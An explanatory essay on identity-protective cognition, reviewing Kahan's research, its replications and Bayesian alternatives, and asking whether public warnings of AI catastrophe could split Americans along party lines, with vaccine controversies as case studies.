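# Identity-protective cognition and partisan division over AI catastrophe warnings

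## Identity-protective cognition and the AI catastrophe warnings it might divide

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to judge evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a group one values. Much of the research on it comes from Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his collaborators, who wanted to explain why Americans keep disagreeing along predictable lines about questions that evidence ought to settle. In the United States, a person's view on whether humans are the main cause of global warming usually goes with their view on whether letting people carry concealed handguns raises the murder rate. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, points out that these two questions rest on entirely separate evidence, so there is no logical reason for the answers to go together. Since 2023, prominent AI researchers and company heads have warned the public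 that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and identity-protective cognition might come to divide people over those warnings.

*Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) explains the theory by comparing what an ordinary person risks by being wrong about climate change with what she risks by disagreeing with her group. What she buys, how she votes and what she tells her neighbours have too little effect to change the climate, so getting the science wrong makes her no less safe. Getting it right can harm her, though, if the people around her hold the opposite view and treat it as a sign of who belongs. They may decide that she is stupid or disloyal, and she depends on them for company and help. On Kahan's account, this motive unconsciously leads her to see evidence that suits the group as strong and evidence against it as weak. He regards this as rational for the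 individual, but it is obviously bad for a society that needs to recognise a danger in time.

The argument carries over to AI fairly well. An electrician in Ohio who wrongly concludes that AI is harmless does not make it more dangerous. A senator or the head of an AI company is in a different position, because their beliefs affect what companies build, and a mistake could seriously harm them and everyone else.

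All this happens only when a factual question has identity meaning, which is when a person's position on it marks them as belonging to one group and opposing another. Most factual questions have no such meaning. Few people would lose a friend over the boiling point of water, for example. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, calls such meanings "toxic". Questions can acquire them in several ways, including through elite cues, which are signals from party leaders, officials or media figures about what their side thinks.

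Identity-protective cognition is easily confused with motivated reasoning and confirmation bias. Motivated reasoning is the broader category, which includes any reasoning steered by a desired conclusion, and it need not involve a group. A smoker who finds fault with every study of lung cancer may simply not want to quit. Confirmation bias means weighing new evidence by how well it fits what one already believes. It looks much like identity protection because most people already believe what their group believes. The two are easier to distinguish on an unfamiliar topic, where a person has no earlier belief to confirm but still belongs to a group.

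### From cultural theory to cultural cognition

The idea that people's way of life shapes their fears is older than Kahan's work. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that disputes about danger are part of a dispute about how society should be organised. Calling an activity dangerous gives people a reason to restrict it and to blame those who do it. So people tend to notice dangers that discredit ways of life they dislike and overlook those that discredit their own.

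Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes the two dimensions along which Douglas arranged ways of life. "Group" is how far people live as members of a collective and rely on one another rather than fending for themselves. "Grid" is how far rank and fixed roles decide who may do what. In the standard example, individualists dismiss environmental warnings because taking them seriously would lead to restrictions on commerce. People who value hierarchy hear the same warnings as an accusation against those in charge. Egalitarians find the warnings easy to believe because they already see industry as a source of injustice.

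Douglas and Wildavsky gave a weak explanation of why this happens. They held that people adopt certain beliefs because those beliefs sustain their way of life, but many social scientists distrust explanations that treat a group as though it had purposes of its own. Kahan and his collaborators, including the psychologist Paul Slovic, kept the two dimensions but looked for the cause in individual minds. One of the mechanisms they proposed was identity-protective cognition, in which the group pattern results from each person protecting their own place in the group.

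They also needed a way to measure worldviews. Wildavsky's doctoral student Karl Dake had built a separate scale for each one in the early 1990s, with the odd result that a person could score as a hierarchist and an egalitarian at once. Kahan's group used two continuous scales instead:

- **Hierarchy versus egalitarianism.** At the hierarchical end is the statement "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country". At the other end is the view that a more equal distribution of wealth would make society better off.
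- **Individualism versus communitarianism.** Individualists agree that "the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". Communitarians agree that society has a responsibility to meet everyone's basic needs.

Respondents mark how far they agree with each statement, and their answers give them scores on two scales, which together define their cultural worldview. Hierarchical individualists tend to worry least about environmental and technological risks, and egalitarian communitarians most. Kahan reports that worldview explained people's views on several disputed risks better than education, income, personality or political ideology did.

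Kahan's group developed the scales on American respondents over several years. Douglas herself remarked on how American they feel, and Kahan suspects that a direct translation into Swedish or Portuguese would work poorly. Some items are also close to policy opinions, so it would be unsurprising if people who think the government interferes too much disliked a new AI regulator. The scales are more informative when they predict what someone believes about a danger. Ordinary opinion polls seldom include them. They ask about party instead, which overlaps with worldview in the United States but is not the same thing.

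### What an AI catastrophe warning is

An AI catastrophe warning is a public claim that advanced AI could kill very many people, escape human control or end humanity. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

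Other warnings mix several dangers. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 19,000-word essay on AI. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, the possible disasters it describes include AI seizing power, individuals creating bioweapons and autocratic states using AI for repression. A seizure of power by AI clearly meets the definition, as does a bioweapon that could kill very many people. Repression alone does not, and neither do warnings about lost jobs, faked videos or data centres' electricity use. A person may care a great deal about these problems without thinking about extinction.

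People can divide over whether a catastrophe warning describes a real danger, what policy should follow, and whether to trust whoever is warning them. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that in the September 2026 dispute over slowing AI, President Trump dismissed the dangers as "things that won't happen", House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium but wanted a summit with the AI companies, and some of Trump's allies saw the alarms as a ploy by the dominant companies to secure favourable rules.

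A person can hold some of these opinions without holding the others. Someone can believe in the danger and oppose a pause because she expects China to carry on. Someone else may want strict rules for AI but find talk of extinction far-fetched, and both may distrust the companies. The distinction matters for the theory because identity-protective cognition is mainly an account of what people believe about facts. Liberals and conservatives would still disagree about how much governments should regulate even if they judged every danger alike, so a party difference over an AI law may reflect only that disagreement.

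People's beliefs may still be connected to their support for policy. According to the gateway belief model, learning that experts agree changes people's own belief and worry, which in turn change their support for policy. If belief and worry have only a weak effect on that support, a message could persuade people that AI is dangerous without changing which policies they support.

The worldview theory also doesn't clearly predict how people will divide over AI warnings. Environmental warnings threatened industry's interests, so people who admire business had an obvious reason to resist them. Many AI warnings, however, come from the heads of the companies building the technology. Someone who respects business leaders and dislikes regulation therefore has reasons both to accept the warnings and to resist them.

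Group loyalty need not explain every disagreement about AI danger. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about matters such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. This may be an honest difference of judgement, but the study covers only the reasons people give, and group loyalty could easily have an unnoticed influence on forecasts that nobody can yet check.

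### Party gaps and polarization

A party gap is the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on one survey question. If 80 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, the gap is 30 points. Suppose a researcher then tests several messages. One might state how many experts, or how many people across parties, agree on something (a consensus cue). Another might argue for a position from values that the audience, rather than the speaker, holds most strongly (moral reframing). The table gives three invented outcomes, and its last column assumes that the two parties are the same size.

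| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 80 | 50 | 30 | 65 |
| Message A | 85 | 60 | 25 | 72.5 |
| Message B | 88 | 58 | 30 | 73 |
| Message C | 70 | 50 | 20 | 60 |

Message A raises concern among Democrats by 5 points and among Republicans by 10, so the gap falls from 30 to 25. Message B raises concern by 8 points in both parties, which leaves the gap at 30 but persuades slightly more people overall. B is therefore the better choice for building broad concern about AI, while A is better for avoiding a partisan fight. Message C narrows the gap most but persuades nobody. It has a backfire effect on Democrats, moving them away from the position it argues for. Knowing that a message "reduced the gap" is therefore of little use without also knowing which party moved and in which direction.

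Polarization is the widening of a gap between groups over time. If the parties' levels of worry are 80 and 50 this year and the same two years later, the parties are divided but have not polarized. If the levels rise to 90 and 55, the parties have polarized by 5 points, even though both are more worried than before.

The gap between parties can widen even when everyone reasons correctly from the evidence. Kahan shows this with an invented experiment on climate change. Three Democrats and three Republicans read a study and agree that its findings are three times as likely if humans are the main cause of warming as if they are not. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, anyone new to the study should multiply their prior odds by three. A Democrat named Daphne moves from odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent, to 3 to 2, or 60 percent, so she now thinks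 humans are probably responsible. A Republican named Rita moves from 1 to 100 to 3 to 100 and still firmly doubts it. The other two Republicans had already taken the study into account, so they rightly do not move. Before the experiment, two of the three Democrats and one of the three Republicans thought humans were probably responsible. Afterwards, all three Democrats and still only one Republican think so, and the party gap has doubled from 33 points to 67.

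### Three predictions

A gap alone is weak evidence for the theory, so more specific predictions are needed to test it. One is that a gap appears only once a risk has acquired identity meaning. Before that, believing a warning does not threaten anyone's standing in their group, so opinion should not follow group lines. Surveys that repeat the same question before and after party leaders take sides can test this. However, Kahan's group found that Americans with opposed worldviews barely differed about nanotechnology, which few of them knew anything about, until they read balanced arguments on it. They then took opposite sides without any party telling them what to think. Kahan attributes this to a general predisposition toward technological risks that people already had. If he is right, AI could acquire some of its identity meaning from older disputes about technology and industry, without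 any politician's involvement.

The theory also implies that the gap is widest among the most knowledgeable or attentive people, contrary to the common-sense view that education should reduce disagreement about science. Kahan argues that fitting in takes little thought, since people can copy their friends, but that skilled reasoners can also find the flaws in unwelcome studies and see sooner what a technical finding would mean for their side. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* reports an experiment in which the people best with numbers were the most divided by party over data on a gun ban. If the same holds for AI, public education about the technology could widen a party gap. However, a wide gap among attentive people may simply arise because they follow the news and so hear more cues from their own side's elites.

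Finally, the gap should shrink when a group's own members vouch for the evidence, because their word shows that a person can accept it and still belong. Kahan and his colleagues saw this with the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Views on the vaccine's safety converged when experts argued against the position that people who shared the experts' values would normally take. This suggests that choosing the right messenger can help, but it doesn't establish that people were protecting their identities. Most people cannot check claims about vaccines or AI themselves, so they have to rely on someone else. A Republican might accept a warning about AI from a Republican scientist because believing it no longer threatens her friendships, or because she thinks he has less reason to mislead her.

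## Does group identity change how people weigh risk evidence?

In most experiments, people read evidence more favourably when it suits their political side. Other teams have mostly failed to reproduce the most famous finding from Kahan's group, that people who are good with numbers are the most biased, but the bias itself has held up better. Researchers disagree about its cause. Kahan's group attributes it to identity protection, but ordinary distrust of a source could produce a very similar bias. The right way to warn people about AI depends on which explanation is correct.

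### Why white men worry less

In American surveys, white men tend to worry less than women and minorities about dangers as different as pollution, handguns and blood transfusions. Education doesn't explain this, and men and women differ even among scientists who assess risks for a living. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed that the pattern comes from white men who value hierarchy and individualism. These men get much of their standing from business, authority and, in some communities, guns, so they have a particular reason to resist claims that these are dangerous.

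The evidence came from a telephone survey of 1,844 American adults in the summer of 2004. Respondents rated the dangers of nuclear power, global warming and pollution, and the researchers averaged each person's answers into one score, with higher scores meaning more concern. An earlier draft of the article, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), sets out the results in detail.

| Average environmental concern | Hierarchical individualists | Hierarchical communitarians | Egalitarian individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
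|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

White men with an egalitarian communitarian worldview were about as worried as everyone else who shared it. Once the researchers treated hierarchical white men as a separate group, neither sex nor race predicted environmental concern in the rest of the sample. In a later post on the website of the Cultural Cognition Project, a Yale research group he runs, Kahan estimates that white men who are both hierarchical and individualist make up less than a sixth of the population.

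To check whether these men are simply hard to frighten, the researchers also asked respondents whether abortion endangers a woman's health. The pattern reversed, with hierarchical respondents worrying more than egalitarian ones. Among white respondents, hierarchical women worried most. The researchers had predicted this because abortion rights seem to devalue motherhood, on which these women's standing depends. In a later post, Kahan adds that hierarchical individualist white men, who worry little about climate change, worry more than other people about restrictions on handguns, private drones and the decriminalisation of marijuana.

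This is good evidence that worldviews and fears go together, but it doesn't show much about how people weigh evidence, because the interviewers didn't give them any. People with different worldviews also have different friends and follow different news, so they may simply have heard different things. The data evidently fit more than one description of the motive, since the 2005 draft attributed the same survey results to "cultural status anxiety" and only the published article called the cause identity-protective cognition.

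The effect of worldview was also modest. Age, sex, race, income, politics and similar characteristics explained 21 percent of the variation in environmental concern, and adding worldview raised this to 27 percent. Among Black respondents, worldview made no significant difference to environmental concern, though the sample included only about a dozen Black men who were hierarchical individualists.

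### Science literacy and climate change

Many scientists assume that people dismiss climate change because they don't understand the science. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested this on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers.

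Concern fell very slightly as people's scores rose, with a correlation of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. If ignorance were the problem, concern should have risen with scores. Higher combined scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap between these two opposed cultural groups was widest among the people who scored best. The researchers found that the gap widened similarly for nuclear power.

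These correlations are very small. A correlation of −0.12 means test scores accounted for about 1.4 percent of the variation in concern among hierarchical individualists. The gap between the groups was large by comparison, with average ratings of 3.15 for hierarchical individualists and 7.4 for egalitarian communitarians. So the study is much better evidence that knowledge does not close the gap than that knowledge causes it.

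The study was also a survey, so it cannot show why the gap widened. One possible cause is cues from elites, which attentive people hear more often. Kahan and his colleagues called their explanation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

Science knowledge may also help more on other subjects. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023) reports that basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of people's beliefs across a wide range of scientific issues, and recommends teaching more of it. This is consistent with the climate result if climate change is one of the few factual questions tied to group identity.

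### The skin cream and the gun ban

The experiment came in 2013, when Kahan, Ellen Peters and two colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results to interpret. They published it as *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. Some participants read that the table came from a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. Others read that it compared cities that had banned concealed handguns with cities that had not. The numbers were the same in both cases. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, who later repeated the experiment, give the figures for one version of the gun problem:

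| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the counts and had to work out the percentages themselves. Crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with a ban and in 84 percent of those without one, so the ban was associated with less crime. At a glance, though, the ban looks harmful because 223 is much larger than either 75 or 107. In another version, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the ban was associated with more crime. Each participant saw only one version.

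The problem is hard, and 59 percent of participants got it wrong. In the skin-cream versions, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. In the gun versions, less numerate participants were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their political side than when it didn't. Among highly numerate participants, the difference was 45 points.

Kahan's explanation is that people check an answer only when they dislike it. Suppose a Democrat who is good with numbers glances at the table above and thinks the ban raised crime. This bothers her, so she looks again and finds her mistake. With the headings swapped, she first thinks the ban reduced crime, so she is satisfied and stops there. A less numerate Democrat is likely to miss the mistake either way. The results fit this account quite well. High numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer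 by 21 points for conservative Republicans and 32 for liberal Democrats when that answer suited them. When it didn't, the advantage was 3 and 11 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The well-known main result was imprecise. The bias was 20 points larger among the highly numerate, but the margin of error was 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4. Unexpectedly, with politics and numeracy held at their averages, participants were about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer was that a gun ban was linked to more crime. The researchers suggested that many people across the political spectrum expected gun bans not to work. If so, people's expectations can change how carefully they read a table, whether or not they are protecting a group.

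### What other researchers found

Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman were among the first to repeat the experiment. Their 2017 conference paper, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, reported that participants were biased towards their own side, but that more numerate participants were no more biased than others. Kahan objected in an email that their study differed from his in "critical respects", including the number of participants and how much they varied in numeracy and ideology. The email is reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website (2017) used Ballarini and Sloman's paper as an example of how judging replications can go wrong.

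Kahan had a point, because it takes far more people to show that a bias is larger in one group than another than to show that the bias exists, and a sample with few highly numerate people can hardly test a claim about them. Even so, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists six papers that failed to reproduce the numeracy effect, three with mixed results, and one independent team that reproduced it, in Australia.

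One of the three is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues. Preregistration commits researchers to their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which prevents them from searching the data for a result they like. Scholars still disagree about what the study found. Stagnaro and colleagues call its findings mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 philosophy paper, lists it among the studies that did not find the effect.

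Researchers similarly disagree over a European study. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans a version about immigration. They say their result reproduces motivated numeracy, but they found no wider division among highly numerate people, and Stagnaro and colleagues count it as a failed replication.

To answer Kahan's objection about samples, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that represents the American population well. They confirmed beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better,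 by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics.

On gun control alone, the result was the opposite of Kahan's. Participants with below-average numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, while those with above-average numeracy were only 2 points more accurate, though this contrast was not statistically significant. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, only about 470 people read the gun version, somewhat fewer than in the original, so the gun result itself is arguably still open. A general law that better reasoners are more biased is much harder to defend, because there was no sign of one across the five topics together.

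In *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, McKenna and Dunning (2024) also found, across three studies with 2,799 participants, that people answered correctly more often when the data suited them. This held regardless of how numerate they were or how hard they tried, and statistical training didn't reduce the bias. McKenna and Dunning examined the reasons participants gave for the answers that suited them, and found that they had settled on the conclusion they liked and attached a convenient reason to it, without finding a valid statistical argument. This fits badly with Kahan's account, in which skilled partisans calculate harder when they see an unwelcome result.

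Even the basic bias doesn't always appear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a version in which 1,114 participants read tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans interpreted them almost identically. This is hard for the theory to explain, since Americans were bitterly divided by party over several of these subjects at the time.

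In a preregistered British study from November 2025, which appears in the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Cognitive control by NOMIS researchers* (2025), 504 people gave nearly 5,000 ratings of news messages. The study found motivated reasoning on both political and non-political topics, so a preference for welcome evidence does not by itself indicate identity protection.

People probably favor their own side when they read evidence, by about 10 percentage points on tasks of this kind, and being good with numbers probably doesn't make this bias worse. The second finding is moderately good news for anyone who wants to teach the public about AI, because it gives little reason to fear that better reasoning would deepen a partisan divide.

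### How distrust can look like identity protection

Suppose two people each think there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. A scientist then warns them that it will. Bayes' theorem gives the belief each should end up with:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the scientist would be to give this warning if the danger were real than if it were not. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. If the first person gives the warning a ratio of 4, her odds become 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. If the second person thinks the scientist would be just as likely to give the warning either way, his ratio is 1 and he stays at 10 percent.

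Kahan would suspect the second person of protecting his identity, especially if his friends laugh at talk of AI catastrophe. He may be doing that. But he may also just doubt that the scientist knows anything. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the scientist is informative, and an 80 percent chance that the warning is noise. An informative scientist would warn 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. A scientist whose statements are noise would warn half the time in either case. Then:

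- If the danger is real, the chance of a warning is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56.
- If it is not, the chance of a warning is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44.

The likelihood ratio is 0.56 divided by 0.44, or about 1.27, which brings his estimate to about 12 percent. His estimate barely changes, even though he has followed the rules of probability exactly and has no group to please. The table shows the results of the same calculation at other levels of trust.

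| Chance that the scientist is informative | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 20% | 1.27 | 12% |
| 50% | 1.86 | 17% |
| 80% | 2.85 | 24% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 31% |

If Democrats trusted AI scientists at 80 percent and Republicans at 20 percent, a single warning would leave people who had agreed beforehand about 12 points apart.

People's trust in the scientist can also diverge. The man who started at 10 percent thought a catastrophe unlikely, so for him the warning is also mild evidence that the scientist is unreliable. By the same theorem, his estimate that the scientist is informative should fall from 20 percent to about 12 percent. Someone who also started with 20 percent trust but already thought a catastrophe 90 percent likely should raise that estimate to 27 percent. To an observer, both people would seem to be judging the scientist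 by whether they liked his conclusion, even though both applied the theorem correctly.

In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand criticized motivated-reasoning experiments because researchers can randomly assign people to read evidence for or against a gun ban, but can't randomly assign their political party. Republicans and Democrats differ in their prior beliefs about guns as well as in their loyalties. James Druckman and Mary McGrath had made a similar argument about climate change in 2019, saying that people who sincerely want the right answer may disagree about which sources are credible and so respond much like people defending their side.

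Stagnaro and his colleagues asked participants about their views before showing them the table. People were 6 points more accurate when the correct answer matched what they already believed. Accounting for this reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1, so party seems to have an effect that prior belief doesn't explain. That effect may be a little smaller than 8.1 points, because a survey question measures beliefs only roughly, and party membership may reflect some of the beliefs it missed.

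Yu and Opfer found nearly the opposite in a study of 1,000 American adults. Highly numerate people showed extra bias towards their prior attitude on the issue, but not towards their political side. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and on average did no better than guessing. The researchers also registered their plan after analysing data from the first 429 people. The result from Stagnaro and his colleagues therefore deserves more weight, and it supports the view that identity has some real effect.

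Distrust of the source is also a poor explanation for that experiment's results. Participants only had to say what a table showed, and the correct answer was the same whether or not they believed the figures. The bias in the table experiments may carry over to AI catastrophe warnings. But those warnings rest mostly on forecasts and expert judgement, so distrust could affect how people respond to them much more than it could affect answers about a table.

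Kahan's side can fairly reply that the calculation doesn't explain where its starting figure, a 20 percent chance that the scientist is informative, came from. A man may have chosen that figure because scientists' past predictions failed, or because believing this scientist would embarrass him in front of his friends. In the second case, his identity influenced the figure before the calculation began. Kahan has found that people are more likely to call a scientist an expert when his conclusion suits their side, which could be an example of this. But honest sceptics and honest believers would do the same, as the falling and rising estimates of trust showed.

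### Different causes need different remedies

Someone who merely distrusts the source needs better reasons to trust it. A scientist could publish forecasts that people can check later, disclose who pays her, or release evidence for outsiders to examine. If this raised the second man's trust from 20 percent to 80 percent, the same warning would raise his estimate of the risk to 24 percent instead of 12. More sources would help too. Six warnings from independent scientists, each of whom he trusts at only 20 percent, multiply his odds by about 4.2, slightly more than one warning from a scientist he trusts completely. Six warnings from the same company don't add up this way, because if the company's statements are uninformative, all six warnings are.

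More warnings from distinguished scientists would do little to persuade someone who is protecting his place in a group. If he gives every unwelcome warning a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning he treats it as no evidence either way, six warnings would leave his belief unchanged. If his ratio falls below 1, a further warning would make him less convinced of the danger, which is known as a backfire effect. He needs people on his own side who already accept the warning, and party leaders who haven't made a position on AI danger a sign of membership.

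Some people simply misread the evidence, and for them clearer presentation may be enough. Yu and Opfer drew the same figures as shaded number lines, so that participants could compare proportions by eye. Accuracy was 75 percent higher than with tables, and the improvement was similar whether the data supported or contradicted people's politics. A chart could also help people read statistics about AI systems' behaviour, but it would help less with a warning that depends on whether a particular expert is right about the future.

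### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could tell distrust from identity protection by measuring people's trust in a source before they hear what it says. They might describe an unfamiliar panel of AI scientists, including its members' training and forecasting record. Each participant would estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, how often the panel would warn of one if the danger were real, and how often it would do so if the danger were not. The researchers would then show half the participants a warning from the panel and the other half a reassurance.

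Each person's starting estimate and trust in the panel determine how far a message should move them. Someone who starts at 10 percent and trusts the panel at 20 percent, as in the earlier example, should rise to about 12 percent after a warning and fall to about 8 percent after a reassurance. Someone protecting an identity tied to rejecting AI danger should respond unequally to the two messages. They might ignore the warning and stay at 10 percent, but accept the reassurance without discounting it and drop to about 3 percent. Distrust alone can't explain that difference, because they rated the panel before knowing which message they would get.

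This would show that people were favouring a welcome conclusion, but their reasons might be personal, such as not wanting to be frightened. To test for group loyalty, the researchers could tell a random half of the participants that members of their own party would see their answers. This should make the unequal treatment stronger if people are protecting their standing in the party, but make little difference if they just want to feel safe.

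People may also change what they say in front of an audience without changing what they believe. The researchers could reduce this problem by adding questions whose answers can later be checked, such as whether an AI system will pass a given safety test by a certain date, and paying participants for accurate answers.

The main weakness of this design is that it needs an unfamiliar source. Most people who follow the subject can guess what Geoffrey Hinton will say about AI, so their trust in him may already depend on whether they like the conclusion. But the warnings that reach the public come from famous people, and the experiment would be least able to explain how people respond to those warnings.

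## How some risks became party issues and others did not

Very few dangers divide Americans along party or cultural lines. X-rays, mad cow disease and the magnetic fields around power lines do not. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, admit that this is a problem for Kahan's theory, because if people habitually judge evidence to suit their group, there should be many more of these disputes. Countries also differ over the same danger. Public fear crippled the American nuclear industry in the 1980s, but the French were proud of theirs and made nuclear energy their main source of power.

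Something therefore has to happen to a risk before people start protecting their identities over it. Earlier risks give a fair idea of what, though the cases are few and mostly American.

### How a factual question acquires identity meaning

A risk often starts to become a party issue when someone proposes a policy to address it. Until then, people have little to argue over. A proposed law, tax or mandate gives the people it would hurt a reason to doubt the danger. A coal miner, for example, has little reason to dispute the physics of carbon dioxide until someone proposes closing the mine.

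Party leaders then take opposite sides. Few voters can judge climate science or virology for themselves, so many of them go by what their party thinks. According to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), people do this instinctively to save effort, and it often misleads them. A leader's speech can also turn the other party's voters against whatever the leader favours.

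When news outlets report that a Democrat has demanded action and a Republican has objected, their audiences learn very little about the danger but do learn where each party stands. One speech reaches few people, and it may take years of such reports before most voters know both positions.

People who follow politics closely learn the positions first, so they are the first to align with their party. A Republican who watches cable news every evening may know her party's line within weeks, while her neighbour who watches only sport has never heard of the issue. A survey at this stage would find a wide party gap among attentive people and a narrow one among everyone else.

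Eventually, so many people on each side share their party's opinion that it becomes a sign of membership, and disagreeing starts to have social consequences. The question has identity meaning only once this happens. Before then, voters may just be taking advice from leaders they trust.

No study has followed a single risk through all these steps, and they don't always come in this order.

### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted infections

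Like HPV, hepatitis B is a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. In 2006, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended the first HPV vaccine, Gardasil, for all girls aged 11 and 12. Dozens of state legislatures then considered requiring it for school attendance, and all but one rejected the idea. States had earlier added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with almost no opposition. During the fight over the HPV vaccine, more than 90 percent of American 13- and 14-year-olds had been vaccinated against hepatitis B.

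Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, trace the difference to decisions by Merck, the maker of Gardasil. Merck asked the Food and Drug Administration for a fast-track review. The agency could justify this only for cervical cancer, so it approved the vaccine only for girls. Journalists eagerly covered a shot for schoolgirls against a sexually transmitted disease, and *The Village Voice* ran an article headed "The Slut Shot". Religious conservatives worried that the vaccine would encourage sex, and the coverage probably also angered liberals who thought the coverage shamed girls.

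Merck then funded a national campaign for laws requiring the vaccine. It worked through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. This choice was almost certain to alarm religious conservatives. Merck also agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with the religious right. Perry ordered that girls be vaccinated before enrolling in school. Reporters discovered the contributions, and the Texas legislature overturned his order before anyone had received a shot under it. Merck soon gave up the campaign.

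Merck may have hurried because GlaxoSmithKline was developing a competing vaccine. Kahan and Landrum think that without the fast track, the FDA would probably have approved Gardasil for both sexes within about three years.

The hepatitis B vaccine had gone through state health boards, which normally decide which shots schools require and whose meetings attract little attention. Most parents first heard of the vaccine from their child's doctor, and they could see that other parents like them were accepting it. With the HPV vaccine, according to the Cultural Cognition Project, the vast majority of parents first heard of the CDC's proposal from cable news and other partisan outlets, where the experts on each side plainly belonged to opposing cultural groups.

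Kahan's experiments suggest that who argues for a side, and how the news presents the dispute, could matter a good deal. *Fixing the Communications Failures* (Kahan 2010) reports that people moved further apart when an expert who seemed to share their values argued for the side they already leaned towards. Kahan's *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* reports a similar effect from news stories that presented the vaccine as a fight between groups.

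Some evidence suggests that a quieter introduction would have worked. Groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval as long as no law made vaccination compulsory. In 2015, Rhode Island added the vaccine to its list of those required for school through the ordinary administrative process.

The comparison between the two vaccines is imperfect, though. The CDC has recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns since 1991, so many parents would have thought of it as a shot for babies, and it was never only for girls. American politics had also become more bitter by 2006. Merck's campaign probably made the conflict much worse, but a vaccine for 11-year-olds against a sexually transmitted disease might well have caused some argument anyway.

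### Hepatitis B becomes a party issue

The hepatitis B vaccine has since become political too. In 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, replaced the members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. The Washington Examiner's *GOP nears schism over hepatitis B vaccinations* reports that in September, President Trump came out against giving newborns the shot. On December 5, the committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending it for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus.

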